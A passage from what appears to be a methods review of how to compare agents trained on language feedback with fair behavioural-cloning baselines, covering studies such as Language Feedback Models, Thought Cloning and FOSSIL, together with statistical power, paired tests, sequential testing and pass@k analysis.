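Tuning can matter more than the method under test. In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022) added five methods for learning better visual features to behavioural cloning and tested them on ten tasks. On average the methods beat plain cloning, but augmentation, a standard technique that randomly alters the training images, gave the same benefit when well tuned. On a simulated running task, augmentation raised the clone's score from 617 to 690, and the best of the five pretraining methods reached 687. Anyone who compared that method only with the plain clone would have credited it with a 70-point gain.

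The cloned agent should score at least as well as the model it was trained from, which is simple to check. The SFT baseline for DistIL scored lower than its starting model.

The extra rollouts need a precise description, because their value depends on which policy produced them. If a policy samples its actions and then clones all of them, the expected update is zero:

Σₐ π(a | h) ∇ log π(a | h) = 0

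Cloning a policy's own unfiltered behaviour does not systematically improve its actions. But rollouts from late in feedback training already contain the improved behaviour, so a clone trained on them would inherit the improvement and hide the effect under test. A fair baseline instead clones the rollouts that the agent collected before any feedback had changed it. If there were several rounds of feedback training, the clone trains in each round on a separate set of rollouts that it collects with its own current policy.

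Filtering by success is worth including as a baseline because it can produce goal-directed behaviour without any comments. Suppose the key is equally likely to be in either arm, and a clone of the left-only demonstrations turns right by chance in 10% of its rollouts. It succeeds in half of all rollouts: 45% where it turns left and the key is there, and 5% where it turns right and the key is there. In the successful rollouts, the turn always matches the key's location, so a network that can see the key and trains on enough of them can learn to turn towards it. If training on comments produces the same behaviour, a success-or-failure label would have been enough. Further controls, which replace the comments with scores or scramble them, test whether the wording of the comments matters.

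The behavioural cloning baseline can be trained on action labels from the same large model that comments on the small agent. This tests whether the agent improved only because the large model knew the task. People could disagree about what counts as an equal amount of help, because a comment and an action label differ in length and in how much they convey.

### Language Feedback Models

One of the few studies to compare feedback with both behavioural cloning and action labels is by Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*. They used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so the results reflect what language models could do then. The agent itself was Flan-T5, a language model with 770 million parameters. It worked in three text environments:

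- ALFWorld, where the agent does household tasks in simulated kitchens;
- ScienceWorld, where it carries out simple science experiments and has about 1,900 plausible actions at each step;
- Touchdown, where it follows directions through Google Street View, with the images converted to text.

The method has four steps.

1. The agent clones a set of demonstrations: 3,500 in ALFWorld, 3,600 in ScienceWorld and 6,500 in Touchdown.
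2. The clone attempts the training tasks. GPT-4 reads stretches of up to 20 steps, judges whether the agent is on the right track and, if so, lists the steps that helped.
3. A second copy of Flan-T5, the feedback model, learns to predict whether GPT-4 would call a given step helpful.
4. The clone makes new attempts. An action is kept if the feedback model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no", Zhong and colleagues explain, and the agent then trains on the kept actions together with the demonstrations.

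The agent thus imitates a selection of its own actions. It receives GPT-4's judgement only as a yes or no for each step and never sees the words GPT-4 wrote.

In the competing arm, GPT-4 chose the next action at points along the clone's rollouts, and the agent trained on those choices and the demonstrations. Both arms had a budget of 100,000 output tokens from GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed.

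| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Action labels from GPT-4 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Action labels in batches (DAgger) | 55.2 | 22.5 | 50.2 |
| Feedback from GPT-4 | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| Feedback from Llama 2 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4 feedback, one round of adaptation | 74.6 | 49.3 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4 feedback, two rounds of adaptation | 76.5 | 50.4 | 63.5 |

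Without adaptation, feedback added 1.5, 1.3 and 2.2 points to the clone's score. These gains are small but exceed the standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points across three training runs. The gains were much larger with adaptation, in which the agent attempted the *test* tasks, the feedback model picked out helpful actions, and the agent trained on those actions before it was scored.

### What the action-label arm can show

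GPT-4 chose actions poorly. Acting alone, without examples, it completed 3.0% of the tasks in ALFWorld, 1.3% in ScienceWorld and 3.2% in Touchdown. DAgger's guarantee depends on a good expert, but here the expert was far worse than the learner. Actions in ScienceWorld averaged six tokens, so the token budget allowed at most about 17,000 GPT-4 labels, compared with roughly 200,000 steps of demonstrations. Adding even this small proportion of labels lowered the score by 6.8 points.

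Zhong and colleagues report a DAgger arm in an appendix. They matched it to the feedback arm by number of labelled examples, not by number of tokens. GPT-4 labelled the correct actions retrospectively, in batches. The DAgger arm scored lower than plain behavioural cloning in all three environments, and only half as high in ScienceWorld.

These results support only the conclusion that GPT-4 in 2023 was better at recognising a helpful step than at choosing one. This makes sense in ScienceWorld, where the actor has to find one good action among nearly two thousand. But the results don't show that feedback beats good action labels. Zhong and colleagues could have obtained such labels in ALFWorld, because they had a planner with full access to the environment and used it in another appendix to check GPT-4's judgements. The ranking could also change with newer models that are better at choosing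 actions.

The token budget did not make the two arms equal either. Once trained, the feedback model can evaluate any number of new rollouts without another call to GPT-4, whereas the action-label arm could get no more labels once its budget ran out. This is a practical advantage of feedback models, but it means the comparison mixes the value of feedback with the value of extra training data.

### The missing clones

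The comparison omits three behavioural clones that could have been trained on the same rollouts: one with no filter, one with a random filter, and one with a filter for success. Any of them might have matched the small gains before adaptation, and two other results in the paper make this a serious possibility.

The feedback model's agreement with GPT-4, measured as an F1 score (which penalises both missed steps and false alarms), was 93.2 in ALFWorld and 83.7 in ScienceWorld, but only 43.9 in Touchdown. A model that approved every step would also score about 44 if GPT-4 had approved 28% of them. Yet feedback gave its largest gain before adaptation in Touchdown.

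The other is the swap from GPT-4 to Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. In a manual check of ten examples per environment, 78% of the ScienceWorld steps that GPT-4 labelled helpful were helpful, against 48% for Llama 2. The agent's score in ScienceWorld hardly changed, going from 47.1% to 47.0%. If much worse feedback gives the same result, the extra rollouts may account for most of the agent's gain there. In ALFWorld and Touchdown, the worse feedback pushed the agent below the plain clone, so the quality of the filter mattered. The swap is only a partial control, because Llama 2 also labelled many more steps helpful, which changed the amount of data.

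The adaptation arm most needs another baseline. Its gains over the original clone were 12.0, 3.5 and 5.3 points, but the adapted agent had practised in the test environments, which the clone had never seen. A matched clone would collect the same rollouts in those environments and train on all of them, or on a random sample the same size as the set the feedback model approved. Filtering the rollouts by success would give the clone information that the agent didn't have, so that version would deliberately favour the clone.

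It would also help to let the agent practise in some of the test environments and keep the rest for the final score. A gain that appears only in the practice environments means the agent has learned particular kitchens or streets. If the gain carries over to the rest, the agent has learned something more general, and comparing it to the clone with matched rollouts shows how much of that came from the feedback.

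### Cloning how the demonstrator decided

A clone can also learn from more than actions. Demonstrations often come from a search algorithm or a script, whose intermediate steps show how it arrived at each action. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, trained networks to reproduce those steps before giving the action. If s is the situation, x₀ to x_L are the recorded steps of the computation and a is the action, training maximises

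log p(x₀ | s) + Σ_ℓ log p(x_ℓ | x_<ℓ, s) + log p(a | x, s)

Ordinary cloning keeps only the action term, without the x.

In their maze task, the demonstrator found its way by breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from the start one layer at a time until it reaches the goal and then traces the path back. The network learned to predict successive snapshots of this search. On large mazes it had not seen in training, it reached the goal every time, while the ordinary clone never did. The ordinary clone solved nearly all its training mazes, so it was big enough to learn the task, but what it learned didn't transfer.

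Another clone got the same snapshots but only had to predict them as a side task, without using them to choose the action. It did better than the ordinary clone on small mazes and no better on large ones. Information about the search was therefore not enough, and the choice had to pass through it. (The procedure clone also does more computation per decision, which may account for some of its advantage.)

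The difference is smaller in a more realistic task, where two simulated robot arms sweep particles into bowls. The demonstrator is a script with access to the exact position of every object. After 1,000 demonstrations, a clone that first predicted the script's current target, such as the centre of the pile, got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best previous clone.

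In *Thought Cloning*, the reasoning is in words. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, used BabyAI, a grid world of locked doors, keys, balls and boxes, where an agent has to carry out instructions such as picking up one object and putting it next to another. A hand-written solver produced a million demonstrations, and fixed rules turned its internal state at each step into a sentence such as "open red door to explore". The agent has an upper part that writes a thought and a lower part that chooses an action given that thought. With m for the instruction, o for the observations and w for the thoughts, the loss is

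L = −Σₜ [ 2 log π_upper(wₜ | m, o_≤t, w_<t) + log π_lower(aₜ | m, o_≤t, wₜ) ]

At test time the agent gets no thoughts from outside and has to write its own.

Thought Cloning compares its agent with an ordinary behavioural clone and with a network of almost identical design and size trained on actions alone. Each method had five training runs, and each run was tested on 512 unseen environments. The Thought Cloning agent beat both alternatives, with p = 0.008 at the end of training in each case. That is the lowest possible p-value in a two-sided test of five runs against five, and it means that every Thought Cloning run beat every run of the alternative. The comparison with the similarly sized network rules out size as the reason.

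Both methods are pure imitation, with no practice by the agent and no comments on its attempts. They still beat clones that copied only actions, in one case by 100 percentage points, so beating an action-only clone isn't evidence that an agent has gone beyond imitation. Comments such as "you should have opened the red door first" contain some of the same reasoning that a Thought Cloning agent gets from its demonstrations. To find out whether the comments add anything, the test has to compare a feedback-trained agent with a clone that was also trained on the reasoning.

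Thought Cloning is also relevant to the claim about abstract goals. "Open red door to explore" is a subgoal that can last for many steps and be reached by many routes, and the agent is designed to base its actions on the sentence. If the trained agent does this, imitation alone has produced an agent that acts on subgoals.

### Clones that outperform their demonstrators

An agent can outperform its demonstrators even if it only copies them, depending on how it chooses its actions. A perfect clone that *samples* from its learned probabilities makes mistakes as often as the demonstrator, but one that always takes the most probable action can avoid those mistakes.

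Suppose a task has ten junctions and the demonstrator takes the right turn at each with probability 0.8, independently. The demonstrator completes 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its rollouts, and so does a clone that samples its actions. The right turn is still the most common choice at every junction, so a clone that takes the most probable action completes the task every time. It does so by averaging out the demonstrator's mistakes, without learning anything about the goal. Taking the most probable action can also remove the mistakes of a group of demonstrators if they make different ones, but not mistakes that most of them share. If 60% of the demonstrations take the wrong turn at one junction, the clone takes that wrong turn every time.

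A clone can also outperform its demonstrator when conditions change. Yang and colleagues recorded demonstrations in miniature Atari games with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that tries out many possible futures in a simulator. The games were deterministic during recording, but at test time they sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The procedure clone then scored higher than the search it had learned from. Yang and colleagues had not tuned the search extensively for these conditions, so a better-tuned version might still have outscored the clone.

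The agent and the clone therefore need the same rule for turning probabilities into actions. In the study of Language Feedback Models, every trained policy took its most probable action. If a feedback-trained agent does this while the clone samples, part of the gap between them comes from the difference in rules, and having the clone also take its most probable action would remove that part.

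## Measuring the gap between the agent and the clone

In the Language Feedback Models study, the clone completed 62.6% of the ALFWorld test tasks and the agent trained on GPT-4's feedback completed 64.1%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the number of test tasks, how much scores vary between training runs, and what counts as completing a task.

### What to score

Success rate is the basic measure, but it barely separates two policies that both mostly fail. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) therefore also reports the share of a task's conditions that the agent meets. The task "put a hot potato on the countertop" has three conditions: some object is heated, a potato is on the countertop, and a heated potato is on the countertop. An agent that delivers a cold potato scores 1/3. The paper compares a clone with an identical network trained by DAgger. On 18 tasks in unfamiliar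 rooms that required examining an object under a lamp, both had a success rate of 0%, but the DAgger agent met 15% of the conditions and the clone met 6%.

Path length shows whether an agent reaches the key directly or by wandering. Averaging it over each policy's successes is misleading, because a policy that also solves the distant cases will have a longer average path. Two better methods are to compare paths only on tasks that both policies completed, or to weight each success by the shortest possible path length divided by the length taken. With the second method, an agent that takes 12 steps where 8 would do scores 0.67.

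To measure recovery, the investigator pushes both policies into the same awkward position, such as against the corridor wall, and counts how often each still finishes the task. If the agent's advantage is much larger after a push than without one, much of its gain may come from practising on mistakes.

The demonstrator's score helps to interpret the gap. An agent that scores 12 points above the clone nearly matches a demonstrator that scores 13 points above it, but falls far short of one that scores 40 points above it.

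### Variation between seeds and between tasks

Zhong and colleagues trained the clone and the agent with three seeds each, where a seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the order of the data. The scores have standard deviations of 0.4 points for the clone and 0.3 for the agent, and a t-test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.01. Because all six runs faced the same test tasks, this is evidence only that new training runs would probably show a similar gap on *those* tasks.

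ALFWorld has 140 test tasks in rooms that also appear in training and 134 in new rooms. Zhong and colleagues don't state which set they used. With 134 tasks, a gap of 1.5 points is two tasks. The standard error of a success rate p over M tasks is √(p(1−p)/M), which is about 4.2 points here, ten times the spread between seeds.

For S seeds and M tasks, the variance of a method's average score is roughly

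σ²_seed/S + σ²_task/M + σ²_rest/(SM)

Running more seeds doesn't reduce the middle term, which comes from variation between tasks. Three seeds on 134 tasks make 402 episodes, but these aren't 402 independent observations, because the seeds share the same tasks. The middle term can be dropped only if the claim is about those exact tasks, rather than about household tasks in general, of which they are a sample.

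Three seeds are also too few to measure the spread between seeds. If scores are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5. A rank test doesn't assume normality, but with three runs per method its p-value can't fall below 0.1. With five, as in Thought Cloning, it can reach 0.008.

### How many test episodes a gap needs

Suppose each policy attempts its own independent sample of tasks. To detect a true gap d with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs

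n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1−p) / d²

episodes, where p is the average of the two success rates. The variance of the difference between two independent success rates is 2p(1−p)/n, and the formula sets the gap to 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5% and 0.84 provides the 80% chance of detection.

Comparing 62.6% with 64.1% gives p = 0.634 and d = 0.015, so each arm needs about 16,000 episodes. Running each of 134 tasks 120 times would not provide enough independent episodes, because the policies in that study always take their most probable action, and in a deterministic game every repeat would end the same way. Comparing 62.6% with 74.6%, the score after one round of adaptation, takes only 235 episodes per arm. Neither ALFWorld set has that many tasks, but together they have 274. With 134 independent tasks per arm, the test would reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points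 or more.

### Testing both policies on the same tasks

Giving both policies the same tasks lowers these numbers, because a task that is easy or hard for both no longer adds noise. Only tasks that one policy solves and the other fails carry information. If q is the share of such tasks, the requirement is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² q / d²

If the agent's and the clone's results on the same task are unrelated, q equals 2p(1−p), or 0.46 here, and pairing doesn't help. An agent that started as the clone will often get the same result as the clone on a task, which makes q smaller.

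| Success rates | Separate tasks, per arm | Same tasks, results differ on 30% | Same tasks, results differ on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.6% and 64.1% | 16,180 | 10,450 | 6,970 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 940 | 630 |
| 62.6% and 74.6% | 235 | 163 | 109 |

The 1.5-point gap is easiest to detect if the agent solves every task the clone solves and another 1.5% of tasks. Even then, the test needs about 520 tasks, nearly twice as many as ALFWorld has. For the 12-point gap, one of ALFWorld's two sets is enough if the agent and the clone get different results on 20% of tasks.

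Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) provide real paired counts in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, once by imitating 200 expert rollouts and once by reinforcement learning (RL) on the same 200 questions. The test included 100 "bridge" questions, in which the second search depends on what the first one finds. Given 64 attempts at each question, the RL agent answered 81 correctly at least once, and the clone answered 73. Treating these results as separate samples gives p = 0.18. But the RL agent solved nine questions that the clone did not, and the clone solved one that the RL agent did not. If the two were equally good, each of those ten questions would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.02 (the exact form of McNemar's test). Between the RL agent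 and the untrained model, the split was 5 to 1, which gives p = 0.22.

McNemar's test compares two trained networks, so it leaves out variation between training runs. A bootstrap over both seeds and tasks includes it:

1. Draw as many seeds as there are, with replacement, separately for the agent and the clone.
2. Draw as many tasks as there are, with replacement, and use the same draw for both.
3. Compute the difference in average score.
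4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

With three seeds the interval will be too narrow, because resampling three values captures on average only two thirds of the variance between them.

### Many comparisons

The results table for Language Feedback Models in the previous section compares six alternatives with the clone in three environments, which makes 18 comparisons. If none of the alternatives had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 60% chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, m. Holm's less strict version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m−1), and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

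Zhai and colleagues call the 9-to-1 split their sharpest quantitative finding. If we correct only for the three pairings of models on bridge questions, the significance threshold is 0.017, and the split's p-value of 0.02 is above it. The result is suggestive and worth repeating with more questions.

Picking the best of several runs adds comparisons that the reported result doesn't show. Shridhar and colleagues selected the best of eight seeds by its score in the text version of the evaluation tasks. The best of eight normally distributed scores lies on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected run's score in that version overstates typical performance. The safest course is to name one primary measure, one baseline and one task set before testing, and to report the average over all seeds.

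### Stopping a test early

Large samples are easy to collect in a text game but not on a robot. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Binary Success* that robotics comparisons often rest on 10 to 60 trials, frequently with no report of statistical validity. Experimenters are then tempted to check the results as they arrive and stop once the gap is significant. With an ordinary significance test, checking five times in this way raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%.

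Sequential tests allow this kind of monitoring without the extra false alarms. In N-SCORE, the method that Snyder and colleagues propose, a running total X starts at 1. After each pair of trials, X is multiplied by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new policy and the baseline, both between 0 and 1. The bet size ξ, also between 0 and 1, may depend only on earlier trials. The experimenter stops and declares the new policy better when X reaches 20. If the new policy is in fact no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a win multiplies X by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so eight straight wins end the test (1.5⁸ = 25.6).

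Snyder and colleagues applied this to recorded comparisons of a pretrained robot policy with one trained from scratch. Across five simulated tasks, a fixed design would have used 2,000 trials. STEP, a near-optimal sequential test for success-or-failure outcomes from *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), needed 1,280, and N-SCORE with partial credit for completed subtasks needed 598. On real robots, the fixed design would have used 500 trials, while STEP needed 376 and N-SCORE 286. On one simulated task, no method reached a decision after 200 trials per policy.

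About half of the saving in simulation came from stopping early and the other half from partial credit. Partial credit also changes the claim being tested, because an agent can complete more subtasks on average and still finish fewer tasks, so evaluators have to choose between the two measures before collecting data. The guarantee also requires independent trials from the same distribution, so tasks have to be drawn at random rather than run in groups by type. To compare more than two policies, Snyder and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, and *AnyRank* (2026) develops sequential tests for ranking policies.

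### The clone's best of k attempts

A higher success rate can come from solving tasks that the clone never solves, or from solving more reliably the ones it sometimes solves. The usual way to separate these is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a task with success probability p it is 1 − (1−p)^k. To estimate it, the investigator runs n attempts, counts the c successes and computes

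pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 67%, which is too low on average.

The ranking of the agent and the clone can reverse as k, the number of attempts per task, grows. Suppose the clone solves one task 30% of the time and another 5% of the time, while the agent solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. On single attempts, the agent leads by 45% to 17.5%. If a task counts as solved when any of 64 attempts succeeds, the clone leads by 98% to 50%.

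Best-of-k requires both policies to sample their actions, since a policy that always takes the most probable action may repeat the same attempt. It also requires a way to recognise the successful attempt, so it is a diagnostic and doesn't replace the single-attempt comparison that the performance claim depends on.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this reversal in models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check of the final answer supplies the reward. The table shows a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's results on 821 held-out mathematics problems during GRPO training.

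| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate of single attempts but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 competition problems at least once, while a trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Because lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score with many attempts (large k), the researchers read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. The base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its own 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing is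 much harder.

The reversal didn't always occur, even in their data. On MATH500, all six RL algorithms they compared scored slightly higher than the base model at pass@256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%).

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but interpret it differently. RLVR typically samples eight answers per problem. If one is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the implied pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is 1 to fourteen decimal places. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it concentrates the policy on fewer solutions. In their experiments, going from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed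 a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A falling average can therefore hide new abilities, and a paired count of problems gained and lost is more informative than the two totals.

Other work from 2026 suggests that the outcome depends on the starting point and the training recipe. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports that RL after supervised training on the same questions only sharpened the model, whereas RL straight from the pretraining checkpoint also raised pass@32. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites ProRL, a 2025 method that expanded the range of solvable problems on some tasks and reached a plateau on others. By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that solved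 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts before RL and 19 after, and solved no new ones. Its developers cancelled a longer run because of this result, though they caution that 30 problems don't give a tight estimate and that they hadn't tried ProRL's recipe. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites an experiment in which Karan and Du reached RL-level performance by resampling the base model, without further training.

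Zhai and colleagues argue that agents with tools are different. On bridge questions, their RL agent scored 33.5% on single attempts, slightly below the untrained model's 36.3%, but 81% against 77% with 64 attempts. They interpret this as new capability. Their evidence is the 5-to-1 split above, which chance could easily produce. Nor do 64 failures prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds once in 64 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 64. In their analysis of the mechanism, they also attribute the gain to a reweighting of strategies the base model already had.

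### What pass@k says about a feedback-trained agent

The RL in these studies used automatic rewards rather than language feedback, so the results don't carry over directly. Language feedback can give the policy information it lacks. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning scored well above its base model at every k they plotted. Feedback containing a stronger model's solutions could have the same effect, and so could cloning those solutions.

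If the clone's curve catches up with the agent's at large k, the training mostly made existing behaviour more reliable. The performance claim can still be true, because users usually get one attempt. The value of k at which the clone reaches the agent's single-attempt score is the number of clone attempts needed to match one attempt by the agent. If the agent stays ahead at every practical k, it solves tasks that the clone rarely or never solves, and finding out why requires the matched baselines from the previous section.

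Neither result is evidence for or against the abstraction claim. The corridor clone turns right 10% of the time, wherever the key is, and so succeeds in half of its single attempts. When the key is on the right, the clone has a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once in 64 attempts. An agent that sees the key and walks to it succeeds every time, so the two are practically tied at pass@64. By that measure training has added almost nothing, even though it has made the agent's turn depend on where the key is.

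## Testing whether the words themselves make the difference

An agent trained on comments can beat a fair behavioural cloning baseline without using the words. Suppose the agent turns left and the commentator writes "wrong way, the key is in the right arm". The comment criticises a particular step and names a place. A reward of −1 at that step would give the same criticism without the place, and in some tasks the agent may need nothing more.

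To find out, an investigator trains more agents on the same data but replaces the comments with something else. Each row of this table describes one of these agents.

| What replaces the comment | Example in the corridor | What an equal score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A number at the same moment | −1 | The verdict and its timing were enough. |
| An arbitrary code for each comment | Symbol 17, always for this comment | The information was enough, in whatever form. |
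| The same words in random order | "right the arm way in key wrong is the" | The vocabulary was enough, without the grammar. |
| An irrelevant sentence | "The bakery opens at nine" | Any additional text was enough. |
| A comment from another episode | "You dropped the key", when it didn't | General information about the task was enough. |
| Comments on actions only | "You walked into the wall" | Corrections of single moves were enough. |
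| Comments on goals only | "You have reached the key" | Information about progress was enough. |

How much information a number leaves out depends on the task. If the key is equally likely to be in either of two arms, a −1 after a left turn provides one bit, the same as the sentence, because only the right arm remains. If the corridor ended in ten arms, the −1 would rule out only one of them, providing log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.15 bits, while the sentence would identify the correct arm, providing log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits. The agent with sentences should then learn faster even if words are no better than any other label. The arbitrary codes control for this because they distinguish as many cases as the sentences do, but the network has no prior knowledge of what they mean. When Song and colleagues replaced comments with a verdict of correct or incorrect, their method did worse, but the change removed information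 as well as words.

Comments from other episodes still mention keys and arms, so an agent can learn from them what tends to matter in the task, though not how its own attempt went. *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) distinguishes hindsight feedback on what the agent has done, such as a warning that it has come too close to an enemy, from foresight feedback on what to do next, such as advice to go right. Foresight feedback can amount to an action label, so an agent trained on it should also be compared with one that clones the commentator's choices.

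All these agents should then be tested without feedback. Scrambling the comments only at test time would show whether a trained agent uses the comments in its input, but not whether it needed their content to learn.

### FOSSIL and its numerical control

*FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) compares language feedback with numerical feedback that arrives about as often. It introduces BabyAI-XGen, a version of the BabyAI grid world in which the experimenter controls which objects, locations and layouts appear in training. The agent sees the part of the grid in front of it as an image, and its missions include picking up one object among several or putting one object next to another.

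Each task had about 12,000 recorded trajectories. In one dataset, they all came from a planner that takes near-optimal paths. In the other, about 4,000 were near-optimal and about 8,000 contained mistakes. The researchers produced the mistakes by replacing the planner's action with a random one at each step with a probability of 0.5 or 0.75. The planner then corrected any harm.

Rules with full access to the environment's state generate two types of feedback. Task feedback is praise for completing a subgoal or criticism for interacting with the wrong object. Affordance feedback explains why an action, such as walking into a closed door, had no effect. The numerical version uses the same rules, but splits one point equally among the subgoals, adds another point for completing the task and subtracts 0.01 for each failed action.

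A transformer with about 90 million parameters, trained from scratch, learned to predict the recorded actions from the mission, images, earlier actions and feedback. A frozen pretrained language model turned each sentence into a vector. Some versions also had to predict the next piece of feedback. All versions are behavioural clones because they are trained to predict recorded actions, and the feedback is about the planner's actions, not the agent's own attempts. Comparing the versions therefore tests what feedback adds to imitation.

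The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs with 128 missions per test task. From the second row on, the training data include mistakes.

| Training | Unseen colour and shape combinations | Unseen colours | Unseen locations | Longer instructions | Larger mazes | More obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of optimal paths | 16.9 | 13.5 | 4.9 | 10.0 | 70.3 | 82.2 |
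| Clone, with mistakes added | 15.1 | 14.1 | 2.8 | 44.4 | 75.1 | 83.1 |
| Numerical feedback | 69.6 | 68.0 | 19.7 | 69.8 | 80.6 | 87.3 |
| Language feedback | 68.0 | 66.5 | 13.8 | 59.1 | 80.9 | 88.3 |
| Both, with feedback prediction | 71.7 | 68.6 | 20.3 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 81.6 |

For the first column, the agents had trained on yellow objects and on balls, but never on a yellow ball. Language feedback and numerical feedback each more than quadrupled the clone's success rate. The 1.6-point difference between them is too small to show that either is better with this many missions, so the gain isn't specific to language.

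The scalar rewards carried less information than the sentences because, as McCallum and colleagues point out, only the sentences distinguish completing a subgoal from completing the whole task. The extra detail may have been of little use because the mission already names the object. If the mission is to fetch the yellow ball, "well done, you picked up the yellow ball" gives the agent much the same information as a positive number.

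The numbers had to come at the same moments as the comments. In a preliminary comparison, an agent given BabyAI's original reward, which comes only at the end, succeeded in 13.7% of missions, against 12.7% without feedback and 69.5% with the intermediate rewards. If the researchers had compared language only with the original reward, they would have credited language with a gain of more than 50 percentage points that numbers can also provide.

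The researchers chose a separate learning rate for each kind of agent after preliminary runs. The language agent's rate was 2.5 times the clone's, and the numbers agent's rate was five times the clone's, with twice the batch size. These differences are unlikely to account for a gap of 50 points, but they could widen or narrow the gap between language and numbers by a few points.

Language did worst on unseen locations. Every test mission referred to an object on the left, though the word "left" had never appeared in a training mission. The language agents succeeded in 13.8% of the test missions, or 14.6% with feedback prediction, while agents given numbers succeeded in 19.7%. McCallum and colleagues suspect that the language agents couldn't connect words for spatial relations with what they saw, so the sentences did more harm than good. The test is severe, but it shows that comments in words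 don't automatically give an agent a general concept of position.

In the tests with larger mazes and more obstacles, feedback about failed moves added 5 to 6 points to the score of the clone trained on the same data. Task feedback added 53 points on new combinations of colour and shape. It is too early to judge from these gains how useful comments on goals are relative to comments on actions, because the tasks were different and the clone already solved most of the mazes. A proper comparison would train one agent on each type of feedback for the same missions.

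### When the comments stop

The language agents in the table received comments during testing, so their scores are not evidence for the performance claim, which requires an agent that acts without feedback.

McCallum and colleagues also ran the tests without comments, and with random English sentences at random moments. In both cases, the success of agents trained on language alone collapsed. In a further test, they replaced the comments with either random English or Lorem ipsum, a pseudo-Latin filler text, and the results were almost the same for both. Agents trained on both signals and on feedback prediction kept 70% to 80% of their original performance, but these tests disturbed only the language, so those agents could still rely on their numerical input. The paper reports no test that removed both signals.

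The researchers regard the collapse as a good sign because it suggests that the agents had not simply learned spurious correlations. They add that a deployed agent ought to cope with bad or missing comments. The collapse could also mean, less favourably, that the agents never learned to recognise the right object and used the comments as hints during the task.

The feedback rules in *Is Feedback All You Need?* (McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2023) make this plausible. The mission to put a yellow ball next to a green box has four subgoals, and the first is to go to the ball. If the rules still confirm arrival, an agent can walk from object to object and pick up the one that earns praise. Agents given numerical feedback could get the same hint. They receive a target for the reward still to come, and the usual procedure is to subtract each reward from the target as the agent earns it,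 so the target would change on arrival too. If feedback acts as a live hint, that would explain why language and numbers tied, and why a reward at the very end was useless. It would also fit the behaviour of the clones, which completed many subgoals but rarely the whole task. They did so even on familiar types of mission, so their low scores are not mainly a failure to generalise.

One experiment counts against a simple version of this reading, in which the agents with feedback found the target by picking up one object after another. In a strict mode, an episode failed as soon as the agent picked up a wrong object. The agents with feedback lost very little, while the clones fell to between 65% and 70% of their earlier scores. The agents with feedback could still have been checking objects by walking up to them, which the strict mode allows.

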